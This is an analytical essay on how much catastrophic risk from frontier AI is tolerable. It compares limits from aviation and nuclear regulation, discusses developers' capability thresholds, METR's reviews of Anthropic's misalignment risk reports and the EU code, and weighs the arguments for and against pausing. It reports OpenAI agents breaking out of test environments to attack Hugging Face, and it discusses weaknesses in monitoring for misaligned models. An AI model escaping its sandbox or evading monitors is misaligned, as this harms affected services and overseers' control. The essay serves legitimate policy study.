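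Aviation regulators based their limit on catastrophic failures on the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and allotted each an equal share. US and European guidance still says that each catastrophic failure should happen less than about once per billion flight hours.

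Aviation safety rules allow less severe failures to happen more often, so the manufacturer's classification of a failure affects how strictly it must be limited. Boeing rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed after such malfunctions, killing 346 people.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year intolerable for a member of the public and a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Executive also says the yearly chance of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000. If the tolerated chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the yearly chance of an accident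 that kills 1,000 people should be below 1 in 100,000. By that standard, the board's limit in the hospital example is 100 times too lenient.

### A limit for extinction

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested limiting existential risk to 0.001% per century, which averages 1 in 10 million a year. That is a tenth of the individual risk that British regulators call broadly acceptable, and it amounts to about 800 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people.

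The nuclear method would give a stricter limit. Growiec and Prettner think humanity would survive natural hazards alone for at least a few hundred thousand years. If the average is 300,000 years, the natural risk of extinction is about 1 in 3,000 per century. The limit would be 0.1% of that, or 1 in 3 million per century, which is about 30 times stricter than the one Hendrycks suggested. Extending the British rule for large accidents to 8 billion deaths gives 1 in 800 billion a year, though that rule was meant for industrial sites and not intended to extend this far. Even so, these results differ too much for anyone to simply take a limit for extinction from existing practice.

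Published estimates of the danger from AI are far above any of these limits. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is 380 times the limit of 0.001%. AI researchers' median for the next 100 years was 5%, which is 5,000 times the limit. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is more than 10,000 times what the limit allows in a century. Anyone who accepts both the limit and one of these estimates must oppose building such AI until the risk has fallen at least several hundredfold.

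Jones's planner, by contrast, would accept a 4.9% risk in exchange for 10% growth when the risk aversion coefficient is 2. The two answers differ so much mainly because a fixed limit ignores the activity's benefits. Ignoring benefits is easier to defend for a reactor, since people can get electricity in other ways, than for a technology that might provide otherwise unavailable cures.

It is also very hard to show that anyone has met a limit this low. In 2010, in work on particle accelerators, Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out that an argument for why a risk is tiny may itself be wrong. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of extinction is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of extinction if it does. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000, or ten times the limit of 0.001%. The developer can lower it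 only by making the argument more reliable, because the 1 in a billion hardly affects the total.

### Limiting what a model can do

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by its size, for example as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but doesn't set a tolerated probability. Developers mostly avoid setting one too, and use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. The developer in the hospital example could have adopted a rule that a model may go only to vetted customers if it can break into a realistic copy of a hospital network in three out of ten attempts.

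Capability thresholds are attractive because testers can check a capability before release, on the company's own computers. To estimate a risk, they would also need to know how many criminals will try to misuse the model and how well targets such as hospitals defend themselves. A capability threshold is also harder to manipulate than a risk estimate, which a manager who wants to release a model can reduce by slightly lowering each of several uncertain probabilities.

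Its weakness is that the same capability can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. If hospitals repair their software, a model that passes the break-in test may pose little danger, while a weaker model could be dangerous if millions of people have unfiltered access to it. In 2024, Leonie Koessler and colleagues recommended that developers use a tolerated level of risk to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. Developers would still need to estimate the risk, but they could do so in advance, without the pressure of an imminent product launch.

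Capability tests also have problems. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the safety organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting it held in July, mentions evaluations that use only a fraction of the computing power available in deployment, which could make a model look less capable than it is. Models have also overtaken the experts who grade some benchmarks. A threshold also does little to reassure outsiders if they can't see it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has adopted a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but chose not to publish it.

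### The developers' frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary, describes that version as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two capability levels. A model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework uses similar "critical capability levels".

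According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and in February 2026 it began separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the company publishes regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. In them, it weighs a model's capabilities together with its safeguards, which is closer to ordinary risk assessment.

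The new policy is weaker in one important respect, because Anthropic no longer promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised the company for abandoning that promise. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The company can still choose to slow down, as it did when it delayed a training run in November.

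There is a case for flexibility, since a company that wrote its thresholds in 2023 had to guess what the models of 2026 would be like. But Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before its August 2026 report, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that wanted to change the one-in-a-billion rule while designing an aircraft would have to ask regulators.

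### Safety cases and METR's reviews

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The simplest argument for an AI model's safety is that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. Once a model is capable of that, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe or that the model wouldn't try to cause one.

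Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all of these arguments. Its section on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with the developer's intentions, consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". A third is that if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A nuclear engineer would assign a probability to each stage and multiply them. Readers can't do that with these phrases, so they can't tell whether the result is below 0.001% or above 1%.

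Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its own models have risen over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the misalignment risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible. For its later model Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than before, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. By August 2026 the rating had risen to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. The commentary adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research could no longer measure further improvement, and that the company had for eleven months overlooked a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

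In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or alignment training, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

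METR's review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's reasoning matters more than its verdict, because a case for low risk that rests mainly on the models being unable to do enough damage gets weaker with each more capable model. Anthropic would then have to rely on the arguments that METR found least convincing.

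METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Careful people can therefore be unsure whether a model has passed a capability threshold, even when one has been set.

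In a March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already on sale, but it is not available for the initial release decision.

Outsiders can't always check the reviewers' reasoning either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access to private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom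 make claims precise enough to falsify. A company's models may do well on an alignment benchmark only because the company trained them to.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The legal duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

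The code's safety chapter follows much the same steps as the hospital example. Developers must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define tiers of risk, normally in terms of capabilities, and say which tiers they consider acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. They then send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and keep monitoring the model after release.

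The code therefore lets a regulator examine a developer's promises, but the developer still proposes how much risk to tolerate. Two companies could set very different limits and both follow the procedure. The AI Office can challenge a weak limit, but it has no official figure to compare that limit with, like the ones for nuclear power or aviation.

Monitoring also depends on developers reporting what goes wrong. Under the code, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the underlying legal duty to report. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty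 may be part of the reason. Nuclear regulators could discover after Fukushima that estimates had been wrong, but AI regulators can't do the same for a developer's estimates if they don't learn of such incidents.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

The procedure begins with naming a hazard, which some critics think makes it unsuitable for general-purpose AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, Howell (2024) argues that risk management developed around software that engineers built to precise specifications. Generative models produce endlessly varied outputs, and people use them in economies and societies that nobody fully understands. In Howell's view, rules that assume known outcomes can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Howell considers some harm inevitable while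 society learns, and prefers rules for particular uses, along with insurance or other compensation for victims.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the EU's AI Act to the precautionary tradition of European product safety law, which sorts products by their anticipated risk and sets requirements to match. It argues that this approach suited older AI models, which were each built for one purpose, but that a chatbot that can write poetry and code and give medical advice doesn't have a single anticipated risk.

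The objection undermines assurances that a model is safe much more than warnings that it is dangerous. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", but nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete. Leaving out a hazard can only make the calculated total risk too low, so if the listed hazards already exceed the limit, the developer has a good reason to stop even if the list is incomplete.

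Risk managers in other fields also expect surprises. The AEI paper mentions that drug regulators continue to monitor a medicine after approving it, because nobody can anticipate all its effects. Several AI safeguards work the same way. A developer that can withdraw a model, trace its use and release it in stages can respond to a danger that its managers never listed, provided they notice it in time. *How do we regulate AI when the future is a moving target?* summarises a report by Florence G'sell and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center that similarly concludes from the uncertainty that regulation should adapt as people learn.

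Howell's alternatives have gaps too. Rules for particular uses would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they broke out of test environments before anyone had used them commercially. Insurers must estimate losses before setting a premium. In the 1950s, they would not fully cover the worst possible reactor accident, and Congress responded by capping the nuclear industry's liability. Insurance could work well for medical errors or leaked data, where claims are frequent enough for insurers to estimate losses. For those harms, Howell's proposals and risk management are compatible.

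### Whether the law already requires it

If risk management is workable, governments might already have a legal duty to impose it. Druzin and colleagues derive this duty from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They sort risks into those scientists agree exist, those scientists accept as possible but can't quantify, and those whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction from AI in the last category and argue that the precautionary principle applies even there, because it now extends beyond the environment to any existential risk.

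International courts have been more hesitant about precaution's legal status. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it part of customary law, which binds all states. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules, which gives it legal weight, but less than a free-standing duty would have. All three cases concerned health or the environment, so applying them to AI requires an argument by analogy.

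A threat whose existence scientists dispute may not be enough to justify precaution either. In a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, an EU court ruled that governments may take precautions under uncertainty, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. That test would have been harder to meet for extinction from AI in 2002 than it is now, after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is evidence that loss of control can happen, but much weaker evidence that loss of control could kill everyone.

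The right to life gives the argument firmer support. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. A government can conclude from this duty that it should regulate AI-assisted bioweapons, even if it doesn't accept the precautionary principle. However, nearly all frontier developers are in China, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it, or the United States, which has ratified it but denies that it creates duties to people outside US territory.

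Even where the duty applies, it requires only reasonable care, and no court has said what that means for advanced AI. The legal argument is therefore most useful against a government that does nothing. It can't provide the number the risk managers needed, because neither human rights law nor the precautionary principle specifies how large a chance of catastrophe a state may tolerate.

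## How caution can raise the risk it is meant to lower

A developer that stops at its own risk limit lowers the danger only if nobody with a looser limit takes its place. Critics of restraint describe several other ways caution could leave the world less safe. Some of their arguments conflict, since some critics expect a pause to end in a sudden leap and others expect it never to end.

### Less careful rivals

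In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up AI research since the summer of 2026, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about stronger ones. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

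Amodei still opposes a halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In the second essay, he says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Until then, he wants the company to stay near the front, where it can push competitors to copy its safety practices.

This argument depends on who would otherwise build the most powerful AI first. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley offers illustrative odds of 80% that things go well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if a competitor does. These odds favor staying in the race, but the benefit is the full 20 percentage points only if Anthropic is sure to win. If it had a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in would improve the odds by less than seven points. Amodei admits that a company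 at the front also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's presence worsens the odds by more than seven points in this way, it should drop out. Nobody has measured either effect, and every developer has a motive to believe that it is the careful one.

In November, Anthropic tried a small delay on its own, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

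The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reports the figure, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one, would postpone them longer. Amodei proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

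| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---:|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
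| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. The project assumes that developers keep to the waiting periods throughout the years of fastest progress. Even then, a 60-day wait gains only about a third of a year, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the effect grew in proportion, gaining the first of Amodei's one or two extra years would take a wait of nearly six months.

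Anthropic kept most of its research going during the six-week delay, which preserved most of its lead but also made the delay a weak precaution. Stopping everything for six weeks would have used up nearly half of a three-month lead. The benefits depend on more than the delay's length, though. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal, a less careful rival will also find it harder to catch up. One commenter wondered whether the company had merely reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check.

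### What a coordinated delay would change

If every leading developer slowed down at once, none would fall behind the others. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) disputes the common assumption that an agreement to do this would need heavy enforcement because each side would gain by cheating whatever the other did. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

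To complete the example, suppose you value a surviving world led by your country at 100, one led by the rival at 50, and one in which neither rushed at 75. Extinction counts as zero, and if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for your country are:

| | Rival slows down | Rival rushes |
|---|---:|---:|
| You slow down | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

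Rushing is the better choice if your rival rushes, and slowing down is better if your rival slows down. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be better whatever your rival did. With these figures, slowing down is the better choice once you think there is at least a 46% chance that your rival will do the same. Inspections can therefore help even if nobody punishes cheating, because they give each side reason to believe the other will slow down. Constant talk of an unavoidable race weakens that belief.

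The result depends on what each government believes. A government that put the extinction risk from its own system at 5% would rush no matter what its rival did, and so would one that considered a world led by its rival almost as bad as extinction. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. Because of the first, shared evidence of the danger matters at least as much as the wording of a treaty.

Coordination is easiest within one country. Amodei wants developers in democracies to agree on limits, but some forms of agreement between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

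An agreement among American developers alone would gain at most as much time as their lead over China. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts this lead at several months or more, while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says it has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Anthropic stresses that democracies still have a substantial lead in computing power. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so China would have to take part. In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

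In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander suggests a fallback if no such deal is possible. The careful companies would build up a lead, pause together just short of superintelligence, and use the lead for alignment research until their rivals are about to catch up. He thinks this time would be more valuable because they could study very advanced systems. He admits that the plan is dangerous and prefers a global pause.

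*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on the programmer Vitalik Buterin's website, objects that this amounts to racing, and asks what happens if every side acts on its belief that it is the good one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also warn that other states might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they believed, even wrongly, that its AI would let it dominate them. The lead that makes an eventual pause possible could therefore provoke an attack before the pause begins.

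A company could also stop first and see whether others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading developer halt its capability research on its own terms, move the researchers to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals carry on. The company would then lose only the time the trial took. Irving says the hard part would be judging from ambiguous evidence whether the company's example was working. Even so, the proposal greatly weakens the objection that whoever stops will be left behind, because that objection assumes a company can't restart.

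### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

Factories could keep making chips during a pause in training. Suppose that developers quadruple the computing power used to train their largest models every year, and that dangerous abilities emerge gradually as that computing power grows from 10 to 100 times today's level. Without a pause, developers would reach the start of that range in about 20 months and take another 20 to pass through it.

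Now suppose developers stop training for two years while the supply of chips keeps quadrupling every year. They can restart with 16 times today's computing power, which is already inside the dangerous range. They reach the end of that range on the same date as they would have without a pause, but with only 16 months' experience of the systems in it. After a four-year pause, they could skip the whole range in a single training run. Critics call this unused capacity a hardware overhang.

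The example assumes that companies keep buying chips at the old rate for models they can't train. They would probably buy fewer, though they would still need some to serve customers with existing models. If the supply only doubled each year during a two-year pause, developers would restart at four times today's level. They would reach the end of the dangerous range a year later than without a pause, and would have the full 20 months to learn. A pause that covered chip production as well as training would leave an even smaller stockpile.

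Governments could also raise the limit in steps when the pause ended. Honest developers would move through the range slowly, although a cheat would have more spare capacity to exploit. Carlsmith adds that inspectors can monitor chips much more easily than new algorithms. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape control become more powerful, so a pause gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. This is a good reason to use the first years of a pause well and not to assume that a second decade would be as secure as the first.

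People can also underestimate what existing models can do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this point to defend reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Without it, he argued, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but faster later. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that progress builds on itself, so a small early speed-up can bring lethal systems much sooner. If every safety researcher accepted Christiano's reasoning, the small speed-ups would add up. The training method later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, and the investment that followed gives Conjecture's reply some support.

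### Controls that outlast their purpose

wolajacy fears that a pause would leave too little hardware, not too much. On this account, only two forces drive AI forward: the steady improvement of chips known as Moore's law, and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and confidence, and wolajacy thinks the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, showed how easily markets take fright. If a pause frightened investors away, only Moore's law would remain.

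Two arguments against a pause can't both fully apply. One is that investors would leave, making it hard to restart, and the other, the overhang argument, is that a huge stockpile of chips would build up. Investors who leave won't pay for the stockpile, and if it exists, restarting will be easy. A critic who uses both arguments has to explain which kind of pause leads to which result.

Losing the investors would also delay AI progress for a long time rather than end it. Computing power that quadruples every year grows about a thousandfold in five years. If it doubled only every two years, a common version of Moore's law, the same growth would take 20 years. People who think alignment needs many years of work might welcome the extra time.

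Bostrom worries that a ban on AI could become permanent. He told an interviewer in 2023 that public alarm might go too far, and that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers that risk low. She compares the worry to someone on fire refusing to let you put out the flames in case they could never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and she sees no reason for the present generation to make a huge sacrifice to prevent later generations from making the decision. She also thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little.

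Some past pauses support Grace's argument. Biologists who stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 agreed on safety rules the following year and resumed work. The US government suspended funding for some research on making viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the suspension in 2017. But the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, which began in 1973 and had no expiry date, lasted more than 50 years. A permanent halt therefore seems unlikely, but a delay of several decades is quite possible. For people alive today, who could die waiting, such a delay may be almost as bad as a permanent halt. Grace's argument works best for those who also care about later generations.

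Controls may survive because someone benefits from them. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* objects to treating the choice as one between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay, because the effect of a delay depends on how people achieve it. Some proposals would place the world's supply of computing power under a single regime, which would give whoever ran it enormous power. Carlsmith has the same concern about an international regime of restraint, especially if it also conducts safety research and decides who may build the next system. It would then hold both the most advanced AI and the authority to forbid everyone else's.

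An unrestrained race can concentrate power too, since the winner might gain a decisive advantage over every other country. The risk of concentrating power under a treaty should therefore be compared with the risk of concentrating it in whichever developer finishes first. A treaty has the advantage that governments can divide authority in advance, for instance by letting one body inspect data centres and another approve new training. This arrangement could still go badly wrong if one government gained control of both bodies.

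### Safety work that postpones failure

Some philosophers think safety measures could be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but won't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be a mistake, because she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall may then kill her.

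Their argument about AI has four premises. A serious failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. That failure is likely to do more damage if AI is more powerful when it happens. Safety measures increase the power you should expect AI to have at that point. And you shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse. It follows that you shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

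An optimist can reject the premise that failure is certain, because it depends on how quickly safety improves. If the chance of failure stays at 10% a year, failure is eventually certain, but if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the total chance of failure over all time is only about 19%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve over time, like hitting a shrinking bullseye, whereas causing damage takes no precision. AI could help to build safeguards, but even if it helped as much as it harmed, safety would sometimes fall behind by chance. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they are analogies rather than estimates of the failure rate, and they don't show that failure is certain.

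The argument also focuses on the first failure. The climber's fall ends her climb, but an AI accident that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. In that case, the early accident would happen in addition to later ones, not instead of them. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but the village should clearly be saved. They reply that losing the village might lead the town to improve its defences. But this reply assumes that safety measures work, and by their own reasoning, better defences in the town would only postpone failure until the attack on the city.

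A limit on the possible damage weakens the argument further. Once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, delaying its failure can't raise the death toll, and it gives people more years of life. The philosophers accept that their reasoning no longer holds at that limit, although they suggest that enslavement or endless torture could be worse than extinction.

The argument still holds as a warning about safety work that encourages further AI development. If better safeguards attract investment or persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back, part of their benefit is lost. The success of training with human feedback may be an example. The warning doesn't apply to limits on how capable AI systems may become. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument, so people who want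 a pause can use it too.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

Opponents of precaution often point to technologies that frightened people more than the evidence justified, and nuclear power is their strongest example. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 0.03 for nuclear power, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels.

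After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. Coal replaced much of the lost power, and in a 2019 working paper the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In Japan, closing reactors raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell and colleagues, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), attributed at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. That slightly exceeds the 1,232 deaths they cite from the accident itself, nearly all of which resulted from the evacuation.

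A much larger but more speculative estimate comes from Peter Lang, who calculated in 2017 that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths if its costs had kept falling and its use had kept spreading as they did before the 1970s. Regulation and public opposition only partly explain why those trends ended. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and construction was often badly managed. Nuclear power's low death rate is also partly due to strict rules. The Three Mile Island reactor melted down inside a strong containment building and released little radiation, while Chernobyl had no such building.

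The best-known case among genetically modified crops is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because approval was delayed. They treated approval as an irreversible step under uncertainty, much as the option-value models of AI do, and calculated how great the perceived danger must have been to justify waiting. But they assumed the rice had been available since 2000. The original version contained little of the nutrient that the body turns into vitamin A, and plant breeders spent years trying to get good yields from the improved one, so opponents caused only some of the delay.

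Wesseler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that delaying insect-resistant cowpeas in Nigeria by one year would lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The wide range shows how uncertain such calculations are, but even 100 deaths would be a real loss, and the case for delay was weak. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the genetically modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

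These cases show that caution can kill, but not how often, because critics chose them to make that point. In other cases, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, too little caution caused the harm. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear examples of regulators acting against a harm that turned out not to exist. An environment agency may be inclined to that conclusion, and some of the other risks were still in dispute. The count also leaves out cases like German nuclear power, where the danger was real but the alternative was worse.

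The worst case for AI, human extinction, is also far larger than the worst case for nuclear power. A UN-backed study in 2005 estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Humanity can recover from an accident on that scale and correct its mistake. Suppose caution about AI caused 9.5 million deaths, Lang's highest figure for nuclear power. In a world of 8 billion people, it would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. The case for caution is weaker if advanced AI would have ended most disease, since tens of millions of people could then die during each year of delay.

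*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* rejects the idea that the risk of extinction makes AI unique. It likens a pause to halting electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies, and argues that major inventions have always destroyed what people regarded as their world. Farming, for example, ended the hunter-gatherer way of life. The electricity comparison is a good one because it shows how much progress a broad pause could prevent. The farming comparison is much weaker because, although many hunter-gatherers suffered terribly, people survived to adapt, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

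Closing Germany's nuclear reactors was harmful largely because coal replaced them. The harm from pausing AI research would similarly depend on what filled the gap. A less careful developer might take over, or people might suffer diseases and disasters that AI would have prevented. A pause in the most dangerous research would do far less harm if ordinary software and specialised medical systems could fill much of the gap.

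### Thierer and Miotti

The policy analyst Adam Thierer draws on such histories in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) to argue that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that opponents should have to show serious harm before the government steps in. In his view, nobody can foresee most of a technology's uses, so requiring advance permission blocks good ones that no regulator would have imagined. People also learn to cope with new technologies by living with them. Thierer would correct problems as they appear, relying on industry standards and existing laws against fraud and negligence. In a 2023 paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he argued that global bans on powerful AI would be unworkable and that enforcing them could create serious dangers.

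Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and three colleagues argue in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that governments should prevent anyone from building one for 20 years. Under their plan, governments would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environments, and license the most powerful of the rest. International institutions would then maintain the ban while scientists learned how to build advanced AI that people could control. Most existing uses of AI would remain legal.

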